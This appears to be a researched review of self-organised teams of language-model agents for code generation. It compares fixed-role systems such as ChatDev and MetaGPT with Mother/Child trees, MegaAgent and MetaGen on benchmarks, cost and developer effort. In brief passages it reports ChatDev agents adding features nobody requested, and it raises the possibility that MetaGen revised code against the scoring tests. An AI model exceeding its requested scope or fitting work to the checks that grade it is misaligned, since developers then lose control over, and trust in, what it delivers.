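# Self-organised teams of language-model agents for code generation, and whether they save developers effort

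## What it means for coding agents to organise themselves

A large language model is a program that continues text, and it can produce working computer code. A coding agent is such a model run in a loop with instructions, a memory and usually some tools, so that it can write code, check the result and try again. Several agents can share one programming job. In most of these systems, a developer decides in advance which agents exist and what each of them does. In a self-organised system, the agents make some of those decisions themselves after the task arrives. This leaves the developer with less design work, but it may also create more checking and repair later, so it is hard to establish whether it saves effort overall.

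A very small task is enough to show how such a team works. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) includes the task of writing a Python function that takes a list of whole numbers and adds up the odd ones in even positions. The correct function is one line long. For the list [5, 8, 7, 1] it should return 12, because Python counts positions from zero, which puts 5 and 7 in even positions. A function that counted from one would pick out 8 and 1 instead, and return 1 because 8 is even.

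### Agents, roles and teams

A bare model answers this request in one pass, while an agent can look at the result and revise it. *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of multi-agent systems by Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), breaks this loop into steps: the agent takes in an observation, retrieves relevant information from memory, reasons, plans, acts through a tool, and stores the outcome for the next turn. On the odd-number task, an agent might write the function, run it on [5, 8, 7, 1], get 1 instead of the expected 12, and rewrite it to count positions from zero.

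A role is the part of the work an agent is responsible for. A developer usually assigns it with a role prompt, which is text the model reads before anything else. *Self-collaboration Code Generation via ChatGPT* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses a tester prompt that tells the model to check that the code does what the requirement asks, report any problems briefly, and finish with a set phrase if there are none. The team's analyst, coder and tester are the same model with different prompts.

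He, Treude and Lo (2024), in *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering*, describe a multi-agent system as a set of agents plus a platform that manages communication between them. They draw it as a graph, with a node for each agent and an edge between any two that interact. The pattern of edges is the system's topology. The graph is a star if one agent, the coordinator, hands out all the work, and a line if each agent passes its output to the next. A separate rule, the protocol, determines when each agent acts and how much of the others' work it can see at that moment.

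### The fixed-role systems of 2023

The first well-known coding teams copied human ones. Dong and colleagues used three agents, an analyst, a coder and a tester, and ran them in the order of the waterfall model, in which each stage of a software project finishes before the next begins. For the odd-number task, the analyst would write a short plan, the coder would turn it into a function, and the tester would report any problems for the coder to fix. All three read from and wrote to a shared store of text called a blackboard. Work ended when the tester found no more problems or when the agents reached a limit on exchanges, set at four in the experiments.

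The tester in this system reads the program and predicts what would go wrong, without running the code. In a worked example, the coder's first draft contained a line that removed duplicates from a list. The tester flagged this line in its report, and the coder deleted it. The same mistake in the odd-number function would change the answer for [3, 3, 3, 3, 3] from 9 to 3. With GPT-3.5 as the model, the team solved 74.4% of HumanEval, the collection that includes the odd-number task, while the model alone solved 57.3%.

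Dong and colleagues also tested the team with some roles removed. Given only an English description of each problem, the coder alone solved 45.1% of HumanEval, the coder and analyst 54.9%, the coder and tester 56.8%, and all three 63.5%. On MBPP, another set of short Python tasks, the coder and tester reached 64.9%, but adding the analyst lowered the score to 55.5%. Dong and colleagues attribute this to tasks with unusual input formats, which the analyst changed to more conventional ones, and they suspect that the model had seen some of MBPP in training. When the prompt also included the function's signature and example calls, the full team again scored highest. The best team therefore depended on the tasks and how they were worded. These results, published in an appendix in 2023, strongly support choosing roles task by task.

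*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) simulates a software company. It splits development into design, coding and testing, and divides those phases into five subtasks. Two agents talk through each subtask, one giving instructions and the other carrying them out, in roles such as chief executive, chief technology officer, programmer, reviewer and tester. A conversation ends after two rounds that leave the code unchanged, or after ten rounds at most. Only the agreed result goes on to the next phase, so later agents don't have to read the earlier chat. When Qian and colleagues deleted the role prompts, the share of programs that ran fell from 88% to 58%, partly because a programmer without a stated preference for graphical interfaces fell back on basic command-line programs. ChatDev used about 22,900 tokens per program (tokens are the units of text in which models read, write and are billed),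 compared with 7,200 for a single-agent tool.

In *MetaGPT*, Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) thought that agents in such systems chatted too much. Their company of agents has a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a quality-assurance engineer, who exchange documents in prescribed formats. The product manager writes a requirements document, the architect turns it into a list of files and interfaces, and the project manager makes a task list. Every document goes into a common pool. Each role subscribes to the kinds it needs, and an agent starts work only when all its inputs have arrived. The engineer also runs its code against tests, with up to three retries.

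MetaGPT and ChatDev each did better in the test designed by its own developers. Hong and colleagues, who built MetaGPT, scored how well the programs ran on a scale from 1 to 4, and gave MetaGPT 3.75 and ChatDev 2.25 on seven tasks. Qian and colleagues, who built ChatDev, used their own, much larger set of tasks and found that 88% of ChatDev's programs ran, compared with 41% of MetaGPT's. Neither result is strong evidence about whether agents work better when they communicate through dialogue or through documents.

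### What the developer writes, and the five decisions underneath

All this structure is text that a person had to write. The example that needs the least text is a two-agent variant that Dong and colleagues tried, modelled on pair programming. One prompt instructs a "driver" to write code, explain it and act on suggestions, another instructs an "observer" to review the code and foresee errors, and a third describes the type of team to both. ChatDev needs a pair of prompts for every subtask, each covering the goal, the roles, the available tools, how to communicate, when to stop and what behaviour to avoid. For MetaGPT, somebody wrote a name, profile, goal and constraints for each of the five roles, as well as the document formats and the procedure that links them.

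Strip away the job titles and that text answers five questions:

| Decision | Self-collaboration | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many agents? | Three | Two per subtask | One for each of five roles in the basic company |
| Which roles? | Analyst, coder, tester | Executives, programmer, reviewer, tester | Product manager, architect, project manager, engineer, quality assurance |
| Who takes which task? | One stage per role | One subtask per pair | One kind of document or code per role |
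| Who sees whose work? | Shared blackboard | Partner's messages, plus results of earlier phases | Common pool, filtered by subscription |
| When to stop? | Tester satisfied, or four exchanges | Two unchanged versions, or ten rounds | End of the procedure; the engineer's debugging stops when tests pass or after three retries |

Somebody has to make these decisions for every team, even one working on a one-line function. In a fixed-role system, a developer makes them before the task arrives. *Agentic Hives* (2026) says the popular frameworks commonly assume that a designer picks a planner, a coder and a reviewer and hard-codes how they interact, which leaves no principled way to adapt when the mix of tasks changes. Hong and colleagues had already noted in an appendix that a real software company's procedures can change as it goes along, and they named self-organisation as an alternative to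 hard-coding them.

A system counts as self-organised here if its agents make at least one of the first four decisions at run time. Deciding when to stop doesn't count by itself, because the tester in a fixed team already influences that decision, and nearly every agent system would then qualify. Some systems are still hard to classify. In MetaGPT, an agent acting as project manager divides the program into files and assigns them, but the procedure requires every file to go to an engineer.

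The decisions can also be made independently of one another. *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) defines an organisation, which includes the set of roles, separately from a protocol, which is a function from a task, a team and a blackboard to a result. The protocol doesn't depend on which roles are in the team, so any organisation can run under any protocol. A developer can therefore let the agents choose their roles but keep a strict order of turns, or do the reverse.

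The term "self-organised" is not very informative unless you specify which decisions it covers. In the framework named Self-Organized Agents, "Mother" agents delegate pieces of a program to "Child" agents. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) lists other systems that make one decision flexible and keep the rest fixed. AgentVerse assembles its team for the task, but one central agent does the recruiting. In MAS-ZERO, a designer agent creates the team, which cannot adapt once it is running. Given the odd-number function, one such system might sensibly create a single agent, while another might still create several.

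### HumanEval and its ceiling

Many of the early claims about coding teams rest on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because models train on public code and would have seen problems copied from the web. Each problem has a function signature, a short description and unit tests (7.7 on average), which check that a given input yields the right output. A solution counts as correct if it passes all the tests.

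The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems solved by the one program submitted. It belongs to a family, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. To estimate it for a problem, one generates n programs, counts the c correct ones, and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that all k attempts come from the failures. The score for the benchmark is the average over its problems. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n. The 2021 model Codex had a 0.17 chance of getting the odd-number function right in one attempt. If that means 34 correct programs out of 200, pass@10 comes to about 0.85. A system that makes ten attempts and can recognise a good one therefore looks far stronger than the model inside it, with no teamwork at all.

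Comparisons on the benchmark also depend on how the baseline is measured. Hong and colleagues reported 85.9% for MetaGPT running on GPT-4 and compared it with the 67% OpenAI had published for GPT-4 alone. In their own appendix, however, GPT-4 alone averaged 81.2% over five runs when a script extracted the code from its replies, which reduces MetaGPT's lead from about 19 points to about 5.

Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval in 2021. Frontier models now score 95% or more, and *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, attributes most of the remaining errors to faults in the dataset. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) reports 97.4% for the best single model on the Python part of HumanEval-X, a multilingual version. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), frontier developers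 have stopped reporting HumanEval scores. A score of 95% leaves about eight problems unsolved, so even a real improvement from organising agents better would be hard to detect.

A bigger problem is that these tasks give a team nothing to divide. Large software is difficult because its parts depend on one another, and a one-line function has no parts. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) tested seven models on writing classes (bundles of related functions and data). All seven did well on an artificial benchmark and much worse on classes from real projects, though some of that drop may reflect missing context from the surrounding code. The 100 change requests in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) are harder still, with a median reference solution that alters 471 lines in an unfamiliar codebase. The best of seven current models earned 67.3% of the available credit, and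 on 80 tasks no model earned full credit in all five of its runs. Vrdoljak and colleagues picked the tasks for difficulty, so this score is a poor guide to everyday work, but it does show room for improvement that HumanEval no longer has.

Old HumanEval results still have some value for comparing ways of organising the same 2023 model on small, well-specified problems. Michels and colleagues argue that success depends on whether anything can check the result, and HumanEval is the most favourable case because the specification is complete and it is easy to build a verifier, which is anything agents can use to check their work, such as a test suite or a compiler.

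### Two kinds of effort, and control

A pass rate also doesn't measure the developer's effort. Developers do two kinds of work on an agent team, and a system can reduce one while increasing the other. Authoring effort is the work of setting up the system by choosing roles, writing prompts and defining the workflow. Operating effort is the work of specifying each task, supervising the agents, and reviewing and repairing their output. For the odd-number function, writing the tester's prompt is authoring effort, while specifying that positions start at zero and checking that the code follows this are operating effort.

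Self-organisation directly reduces authoring effort, since the agents make decisions that a developer would otherwise have written down. But a developer only has to write those decisions down once and can reuse them for every later task. Dong and colleagues kept their role instructions the same across their case studies, from short functions to a small game and a weather website. If leaving the roles to the agents saved ten hours of setup but added six minutes of checking per task, the extra checking would cancel the saving after a hundred tasks.

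Operating effort is harder to measure, and few of the early papers tried. Hong and colleagues counted the manual corrections, of up to three lines each, that a program needed before it worked. ChatDev's programs needed 2.5 on average and MetaGPT's needed 0.83. MetaGPT's figure rose to 2.25 without the step in which the engineer agent runs its own code, so nearly all of its advantage came from having a verifier rather than from the company structure. The count also leaves out the time a person spends finding out what to correct, which may well be the larger part of the effort. *A Survey on Code Generation with LLM-based Agents* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer who now defines tasks, supervises and does the final review, and who often puts unexpected effort into repairing defects that unit tests miss.

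Controllability is how well a developer can predict, inspect, restrict and correct what the agents do. Fixed roles help with prediction, because the developer can read the order of work before anything runs, and with inspection, because each stage produces a plan, a design or a report. Even with fixed roles, ChatDev's agents added features that nobody had requested, such as graphical interfaces and harder game levels, which Qian and colleagues counted as a benefit. Correction was also awkward in MetaGPT, where Hong and colleagues list the difficulty of interrupting an agent mid-run, or restarting it from a chosen point, as a limitation. Qi and colleagues warn that as agents come to depend more closely on one another, their joint behaviour gets harder to predict and its failures harder to trace. If the agents also choose the roles and the order of work, the developer cannot read those in advance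 and has to reconstruct them from the logs.

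## Splitting a program and creating an agent for each part

Agents can organise themselves by copying the structure of the program they are writing. An agent breaks a function into smaller functions, and each smaller function gets its own agent. *Self-Organized Agents* (Ishibashi and Nishimura, 2024) presents a system built this way. Ishibashi and Nishimura argue that a single agent struggles with large programs because it has to keep the whole program in its input while it writes and debugs. Models can read only a limited amount of text at once, and they perform worse as their input grows. If each agent handles one small function, the argument goes, a larger program only needs more agents.

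### Mothers and Children

The system has two kinds of agent. A Child writes one function. A Mother also writes a function, but can leave parts of it to new agents that it creates. Ishibashi and Nishimura use the example of is_sum_of_odds_ten, a function that checks whether the odd numbers in a list add up to ten:

1. The first Mother, known as the root, receives a description of the function and some unit tests.
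2. It writes a skeleton. This is code that calls get_odd_numbers to pick out the odd numbers and sum_of_numbers to add them, although neither subfunction exists yet. The model chooses how many subfunctions there are and what they do.
3. It writes a description and tests for each subfunction, and creates an agent for each.
4. The new agents write their functions, in parallel if need be, without seeing the code of is_sum_of_odds_ten.
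5. The system joins the pieces into one program and runs the root's tests on it.
6. The root turns the test results into written feedback and revises its own code. Each agent below it receives this feedback along with the root's old and new code, and uses them and its own test results to revise its function. In a deeper tree, every Mother does the same for the agents below it.
7. The last two steps repeat up to a limit, which was eight rounds in the experiments.

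The model decides how many agents there are and what each is responsible for, while the developer decides the rest. Information passes only between a Mother and the agents it created, and a depth limit stops the tree of agents from growing forever. Agents at the limit are Children, which cannot create others.

If the root is at depth 1, every Mother creates b agents, and Children sit at depth D, the number of agents is

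N = 1 + b + b² + … + b^(D−1) = (b^D − 1) / (b − 1), for b greater than 1.

The example has two subfunctions and a depth of 2, which gives three agents. One more level would give seven, and three subfunctions per Mother with a depth of 5 would give 121. Ishibashi and Nishimura set the depth limit to 2 by hand in all their experiments. On this count the root was the only Mother, so the system split each problem once and never split the parts again. (One line of the published pseudocode conflicts with the rest about where Children begin, so the count rests on the most plausible reading.)

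### A gain of eight problems

Using GPT-3.5, the system solved 71.4% of HumanEval's 164 problems. Reflexion, a single agent that also used GPT-3.5, solved 66.5%, or about eight fewer problems.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) is a reasonable baseline. It uses a loop of trial and error in which the model writes tests, of which the system keeps at most six, then writes the function and runs the tests. If any fail, the model writes a short note about what went wrong and reads it before trying again. With GPT-4, this raised the HumanEval score from 80.1% to 91%. The loop depends heavily on the tests. On 50 hard Rust programming problems, GPT-4 alone solved 60% and Reflexion solved 68%, but Reflexion without tests solved only 52% because the agent kept editing programs that were already correct.

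Luck could explain much of the gap between the two systems, because Ishibashi and Nishimura report a single score for each, and a score near 70% on 164 problems has a standard error of about 3.6 points. They also gave Reflexion six unit tests and their own system one. This could have helped either system, because more tests catch more mistakes but also create more chances for a wrong test to reject a correct program.

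The paper reports no token counts or costs, but the team probably used much more computation than the single agent. In each round, every agent writes feedback and then revises its code. If each step takes one model call, three agents make 48 calls over eight rounds, and a single agent makes 16. Reflexion also stops as soon as its tests pass, whereas the team's published algorithm runs every round. Some of the team's higher score may come from these extra attempts.

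The results also leave out fixed-role teams. Ishibashi and Nishimura took their score for GPT-3.5 working alone from Dong and colleagues, but didn't include the 74.4% that the three-role team reached in the same paper. The experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer self-organisation to fixed roles. It doesn't prove that fixed roles are better either, because the two groups may have used different versions of GPT-3.5.

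The paper's full title includes "ultra large-scale code generation", but HumanEval only tests single functions. As evidence that the system scales, Ishibashi and Nishimura show that it wrote more code in total than Reflexion while each agent wrote less. But more code for the same function isn't a gain in itself. A programmer could write is_sum_of_odds_ten in one line, and a reviewer who gets three functions instead has more to read for the same result. Ishibashi and Nishimura acknowledge that the system's value for complex, real-world software is still unknown.

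### MegaAgent

A second system, *MegaAgent* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), lets the tree grow without a preset depth. It is designed to work without the written procedures that systems such as MetaGPT depend on. A "boss" agent splits the task and writes instructions for a first group of agents. Any of these can recruit helpers, who can recruit helpers of their own. The groups work in parallel and exchange messages through their leaders, and a version-control system merges their edits to shared files. Each agent keeps a checklist, each leader reviews its group's work, and the boss reviews everything at the end.

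Wang and colleagues tested coding by having each system build a game of Gobang with a computer opponent. In Gobang, the first player to get five pieces in a row wins. Running on GPT-4o, MegaAgent used seven agents and finished in 800 seconds. Its game ran, accepted the user's moves, made its own moves and ended when it should. MetaGPT took 480 seconds, and none of its three attempts produced a computer opponent that could move. In one error, it wrote tic-tac-toe instead. The other three systems also failed.

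The test covered one small game, and the conditions favoured MegaAgent. Wang and colleagues gave MetaGPT a single line, "Develop a Gobang game with an AI". Their prompt for MegaAgent runs to about 200 words and includes a worked example of a job description, a requirement that tasks be detailed and indivisible, and a warning that every employee is lazy and will do only what the instructions mention. A person therefore still wrote a procedure, in effect, though it was shorter and more general than the one built into MetaGPT. MegaAgent's agents could also run their code, while Wang and colleagues blame MetaGPT's failures partly on a lack of tools to run and debug its programs. Hong and colleagues' design for MetaGPT includes a step for running and debugging code, so the test may have compared a team that could check its programs with one that couldn't.

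MegaAgent also used about 1.23 million tokens and cost $6.90, compared with 83,000 tokens and $0.61 for MetaGPT. Most of the tokens were messages between agents that other agents then had to read. MegaAgent produced a working game, but the prompt had asked for "a very strong AI" and Wang and colleagues describe the result as naive. Their criteria only required that the opponent could move.

They then removed parts of the system. Without parallel work, the team still met all four criteria but needed 4,505 seconds. When leaders could not recruit helpers, the game got stuck in an infinite loop that the agent in charge of the computer opponent couldn't fix. Without reviews, the team finished in 300 seconds, but the game carried on after a player got five in a row, and no agent noticed. The reviews took much of the time but also caught the mistake that mattered most to a player.

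The often-quoted figure of 590 agents comes from a policy-writing task, not a coding one. Wang and colleagues asked MegaAgent to write policies for an imaginary nation, with "ministers" who drafted documents and recruited "citizens" to comment on them. The run took 2,991 seconds on the cheaper GPT-4o mini. Five language models judged an average of 27.4 of the 31 policies reasonable. A health policy can be vague or clash with a finance policy and still read well, whereas two pieces of code that use incompatible data formats will crash. The run shows that the message system can handle hundreds of agents, but gives almost no information about whether they could write a program together.

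### When the first split or the tests are wrong

Everything further down a tree depends on the choices made at the top. Suppose the root in the earlier example describes get_odd_numbers as returning the numbers in odd positions. The Child can't see the root's code, so it writes a correct function for the wrong description. The Child's tests also come from the root and probably contain the same misunderstanding, so the function passes them. The fault appears only when the system runs the whole program, and only if the root's own tests are right.

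Feedback can repair a fault like this if the root agent recognises it. A bad division of the work is harder to repair because, in Ishibashi and Nishimura's published algorithm, the revision rounds rewrite the code of existing agents but never add or remove agents or define a new set of subfunctions.

*Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) describes a case in which the first split made a task impossible. The goal was to find a program that turned given input lists into given output lists. One component proposed an intermediate result, and another, the solver, searched for an operation that would produce it. The first proposal required the number 1 to become 1 in the first position of a list and 16 in the last. No available operation could do this, so the whole task failed. A component trained to propose steps that the solver could carry out instead proposed dividing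 every number by three, and the remaining steps then worked. A bad split might be harder to spot with an agent that writes Python, because it has far more operations available than this solver and can nearly always produce something that fits a strange description.

Wrong tests can pass a faulty program, which ends the work too early, or fail a correct one, which leads to needless rewriting. Shinn and colleagues found that, among Python programs that passed Reflexion's own tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP. Reflexion scored 77.1% on MBPP, while GPT-4 alone scored 80.1%.

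A tree of agents needs correct tests at every node. *PaT* (Yoon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that when the small model Qwen3 4B wrote tests for HumanEval, all the tests were correct for 63.4% of problems. If that rate applied independently to every function in a tree, all three functions in the example would have correct tests about 25% of the time, and all seven in a tree one level deeper about 4%. Subfunctions are easier to test than whole problems and stronger models write better tests, so the real odds should be higher, but they still fall with each added agent.

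Yoon and colleagues designed PaT to avoid unnecessary splits. The model first tries to write the whole function, several times if necessary. A planner splits the problem only if every attempt fails the tests, and each part then goes through the same procedure. If the assembled program fails, the planner can split the problem differently and reuse the parts that worked. If a new plan passes no more tests than the last one, the system stops, since the tests may be wrong.

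They compared PaT with FunCoder, the system from *Divide-and-Conquer Meets Consensus* (2024), which always splits first. FunCoder generates several versions of each function, runs them on the same inputs and keeps the one whose behaviour agrees most with the others. This removes the need to predict correct outputs, though a misunderstanding that most versions share would still win. The table shows the results for Qwen3 4B, averaged over HumanEval, MBPP and versions of both with stricter tests:

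| Method | Problems solved | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| One direct attempt | 76.1% | 1.0 |
| Best of five direct attempts | 77.0% | 3.4 |
| FunCoder: always split first | 81.2% | 8.3 |
| PaT: split only after failure | 83.1% | 4.9 |

This is better evidence for splitting than the HumanEval result for Self-Organized Agents, because extra attempts alone added less than one point. It also supports splitting only when a direct attempt has failed. However, splitting is partly a substitute for using a better model. The larger Qwen3 32B solved 83.4% in one direct attempt, and Yoon and colleagues note that running the small model with FunCoder often costs more than using the large one directly.

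### Whole repositories

Later work has tested splitting on complete software projects, using other systems. In *CodeTeam* (Wang, 2026), several "architect" agents draft competing designs before any "developer" agent writes code, so the project doesn't depend on one agent's first idea. Wang found that two other features, up-to-date briefs on the interfaces between parts and a cycle of testing and repair, did most to make the parts fit together and pass tests. CodeTeam's roles are fixed, so these results support careful splitting more than self-organisation.

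Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, came closer to the original idea. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and let a main agent decide whether to create subagents and how to divide the work. The agents had to build whole programs and libraries, which hidden tests checked. On randomly drawn tasks, subagents raised the share of tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost.

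Splitting a program gave teams an early lead on NL2Repo, a benchmark that tests each module of a library separately. After five minutes, teams running on GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47.2% of its tests and single agents passed 16.9%, although the gap shrank to about 3 points by the end. Teams had no early lead on ProgramBench, which runs the finished program from end to end. The parts could not pass its tests until the main agent had written the file that connects them, and it wrote that file later than a single agent did.

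Lyu and colleagues also saw a split fail when agents built an interpreter for the programming language Lua. The main agent wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. Two of the libraries needed access to the core's record of which functions were running, but no agent was assigned to provide it. The single agent passed 76 tests that the team failed, and 69 of those depended on this access. Each setup was run only once, but this kind of failure is to be expected when agents write parts without seeing the code that will use them.

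While working on a compiler for the Solidity language, the main agent added an error check that rejected any text string followed by a line break. Every Solidity import line contains such a string. The agent then ran 27 tests of its own, but they all used one-line programs and missed the fault. Single agents also made such mistakes, but the teams broke working code more often and more severely.

Splitting did help on one hard task, a program that displays differences between files. A single agent on GPT-5.6 Sol wrote all 7,728 lines in one file, while the team spread its code over 22 files and scored higher even at equal cost. Lyu and colleagues treat this as a case study because they ran each setup only once.

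These teams had a main agent and the subagents it started, so they too provide little evidence about deep trees. Lyu and colleagues cite 2026 work by Yuan and colleagues, who found that neither more agents nor deeper recursion consistently improved results. That finding weakens the hope that a system can handle ever larger programs just by adding levels.

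## Having a model write the roles for each task

In a tree of agents, every agent has the same kind of job, writing a function. A model can also invent the jobs. For the odd-number task, it might write a prompt for an agent that checks how positions are counted. *MetaGen* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. For coding, the system keeps three standard agents and has a model called the Architect design specialists to work alongside them.

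### How the Architect builds a team

For each task, the Architect proposes three roles. Each has a name, a description, two prompt templates (one for standing instructions and one for the task) and a list of tools. MetaGen discards any role whose prompt lacks a required part, such as the slot for the task text, or contains a banned word. These crude checks address a real problem. According to *Evolutionary Generation of Multi-Agent Systems*, methods that have a model write a whole team as program code often produce teams that fail to run.

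A novelty score then removes roles that are too much like others. A small language model turns each role's description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions end up close together. The score for a candidate role c is

S(c) = λ · min d(c, r) + (1 − λ) · min d(c, r′),

where d is the distance between two descriptions, r stands for any role already in the library, and r′ for any other candidate. The first minimum is therefore the distance to the most similar stored role, and the second is the distance to the most similar rival. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each counts. A candidate joins the library only if its score is above a threshold and among the highest.

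Suppose the Architect proposes an index checker, an edge-case tester and a boundary tester for the odd-number function. With λ at 0.5 and invented distances, the index checker is 0.5 from the nearest stored role and 0.6 from the nearest other proposed role, so it scores 0.55. The two testers are each 0.3 from the nearest stored role but only 0.1 from each other, so both score 0.2. With a threshold of 0.25, MetaGen keeps the index checker and rejects both testers, although it would be sensible to keep one of them.

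The score also measures only how different a role is, not how useful, so a role irrelevant to the task can score highly. MetaGen accounts for relevance in the next step, when it picks two roles from the library, which now includes the new ones. It gives each role a second score, a weighted sum of features such as the words in its prompt, its tools, its similarity to the task and its past record. It usually picks the roles with the highest scores, but with a probability of 15% it explores by picking at random.

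The two chosen roles join a chain that Wang and colleagues wrote by hand for coding tasks, in which a dispatcher passes on the request, a programmer writes the code and an evaluator checks it. MetaGen scores each possible link between agents much as it scores roles, and adds those that score above a threshold unless they would create a loop. The Architect can therefore add an index checker alongside the programmer, but it can't remove the programmer.

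### Revising the team and storing roles

If the evaluator finds a fault, MetaGen can change the team and try again. It looks for an agent whose messages were repetitive, unstable or too long, and rewrites that agent's prompt using the error messages. For example, if the odd-number function returned 1 instead of 12 for [5, 8, 7, 1], the new prompt might tell the index checker that Python counts from zero. MetaGen can also switch off or swap one of the optional links. The cycle ends when the program passes or the system reaches a limit on rounds. This step sets MetaGen apart from most automatic systems, which, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues observe in *MAS²*, generate a team once and then use it unchanged.

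After each task, the system updates the weights it uses to choose roles and links. It first computes a reward,

R = pass − 0.001 · C,

where pass is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and C is the number of tokens used. It then adds 0.15 · R · f to the weights, where f is the list of features of the role or link it chose. Choices that led to cheap successes should become more likely.

The published settings make it doubtful that the rule works quite like this. Wang and colleagues don't specify the unit of C, and MetaGen used about 2,200 tokens per HumanEval problem in one experiment. If C counts single tokens, a successful run gets a reward of 1 − 2.2 = −1.2, so the update penalises a team that got the answer right. If C counts thousands of tokens, the penalty is about 0.002 and token use hardly affects the reward.

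MetaGen also stores the most effective new roles from each successful run in a library and favours them in later tasks, so the Architect doesn't have to create the same role twice. But if the evaluator wrongly passes a faulty program, the roles that produced it can enter the library and affect later tasks.

### Five more problems out of 164

The closest rival in MetaGen's tests was G-Designer (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2024), which assigns the roles beforehand and adapts only the links between agents. It starts from a simple chain of agents and uses a small neural network, trained on 40 or 80 example tasks, to estimate which links would help with the task at hand. When the task was to write a function that measures the length of a string, it cut a team of five down to an algorithm designer and a programmer. Comparing it with MetaGen is therefore a rough test of whether writing new roles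 adds any benefit beyond choosing which agents communicate.

Wang and colleagues ran every system on the same model, DeepSeek-V3, and averaged three runs. The last column converts their HumanEval percentages into problems solved out of 164:

| System | HumanEval | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, plain prompt | 65.2% | 107 |
| One agent, asked to reason step by step | 89.0% | 146 |
| One agent, given worked examples | 92.1% | 151 |
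| Fixed chain of agents | 90.2% | 148 |
| Fixed tree of agents | 93.9% | 154 |
| G-Designer | 94.2% | 154.5 |
| MetaGen without role generation | 92.1% | 151 |
| MetaGen | 95.1% | 156 |

MetaGen solved about one and a half more problems than G-Designer, two more than the fixed tree and five more than a single agent with worked examples in its prompt. Wang and colleagues don't report how much the scores varied between runs. In *SEMAG*, Peng, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested a different coding team and competing methods on HumanEval with GPT-4o, and found standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.8 points, or one to three problems. MetaGen's leads over G-Designer and the fixed tree could easily be luck.

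MetaGen solved five more problems with role generation than without it, which is the best evidence that writing roles helps. Without role generation, the rest of the system did no better than a single well-prompted agent. But some of the gain probably comes from memory, since a system that creates no new roles has little to store. Wang and colleagues also switched off three other parts one at a time, and each removal lowered the score by 1.2 to 2.4 points. The four losses add up to 9 points, while MetaGen's lead over the fixed chain is only 4.9. Either the parts overlap in what they do or some of the losses are noise, so it would be wrong to attribute exactly five problems to role generation.

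The fixed tree's results are a better argument for adapting the team. The tree came close to MetaGen on code, but on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 55.3%, compared with 77.6% for a single agent with a plain prompt and 94.8% for MetaGen. Using the tree for everything would therefore be a poor choice for a developer with a wide mix of tasks, though one who only needs Python functions could keep it and solve perhaps two fewer problems out of 164.

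Wang and colleagues tested such a mix with a stream of 150 questions, the last 50 of them from HumanEval. MetaGen solved all 50, a version with frozen roles and links solved 47, and a version that changed its links at random solved 48. These differences of two or three problems are also too small to settle much.

### Which tests did the evaluator see?

All these scores depend on which tests the evaluator ran, and Wang and colleagues don't specify them. It could have used the example calls in the problem description, tests that an agent wrote, or the benchmark's own unit tests. They write that MetaGen has no access to the correct answer during a run, which suggests that the scoring tests were hidden. But they also list test outcomes among the signals that trigger a revision, without saying where those tests came from.

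If the evaluator did use the scoring tests, MetaGen could have kept revising until they passed, while the single agent had one attempt and no feedback. When Wang and colleagues switched off either revision within a task or memory between tasks, MetaGen solved four fewer problems and its score fell to 92.7%. Both features depend on the evaluator's verdict, so most of the five-problem lead over a single agent could depend on whether the evaluator used the scoring tests. Peng and colleagues were clearer about MBPP, where they gave their agents one test per problem and left it out of the scoring.

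### The missing single agent in the token table

Wang and colleagues report that MetaGen used 1.2 million tokens, about 86% fewer than G-Designer's 8.5 million. This comparison is much weaker than the accuracy results because they measured token use with GPT-4 instead of DeepSeek-V3, and the table doesn't name the benchmark or include a single-agent baseline.

The figures for G-Designer and the three other rivals are identical to those that Zhang and colleagues published in 2024 for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, so Wang and colleagues probably reused them. The ratio is meaningful only if MetaGen answered the same questions under the same conditions, and even then it shows a saving on school maths alone.

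The 150-question stream gives a better idea of how many tokens coding takes. MetaGen used an average of 2,196 tokens per HumanEval problem in the stream, and the version with frozen roles and links used 2,208, so adapting the team made almost no difference to token use.

A different experiment measured how many tokens a single agent uses. In *Reward-Guided Autoregressive Graph Generation for Efficient Multi-Agent Communication Topology Design*, Suwannapichat, Changaival and colleagues (2026) ran several systems ten times each on 121 HumanEval problems, using the small model Qwen3-4B. One call to the model used 262 tokens and solved 73.2% of the problems. G-Designer used 2,851 tokens, almost eleven times as many, and solved 80.1%. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, G-Designer used fifty times as many tokens as one call and scored 11 points lower.

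If DeepSeek-V3 also needed about 262 tokens for a direct answer, MetaGen's 2,200 would be roughly eight times as many as a single agent uses. The ratio is probably lower for the agent that scored 92.1%, because the worked examples in its prompt also use tokens.

Suwannapichat and colleagues also found a way to adapt a team with less computation and no new roles. Their system picks agents one at a time from a prewritten pool and chooses which earlier agents' output each one receives. In training, a correct result counts for 60% of the reward, a small team for 30% and a small number of links between agents for 10%. The system solved 83.2% of the problems, 3 percentage points more than G-Designer, and used 1,715 tokens per problem, 40% fewer than G-Designer. However, it needs training tasks with known answers, and its developers would have to collect the training data again for a different model.

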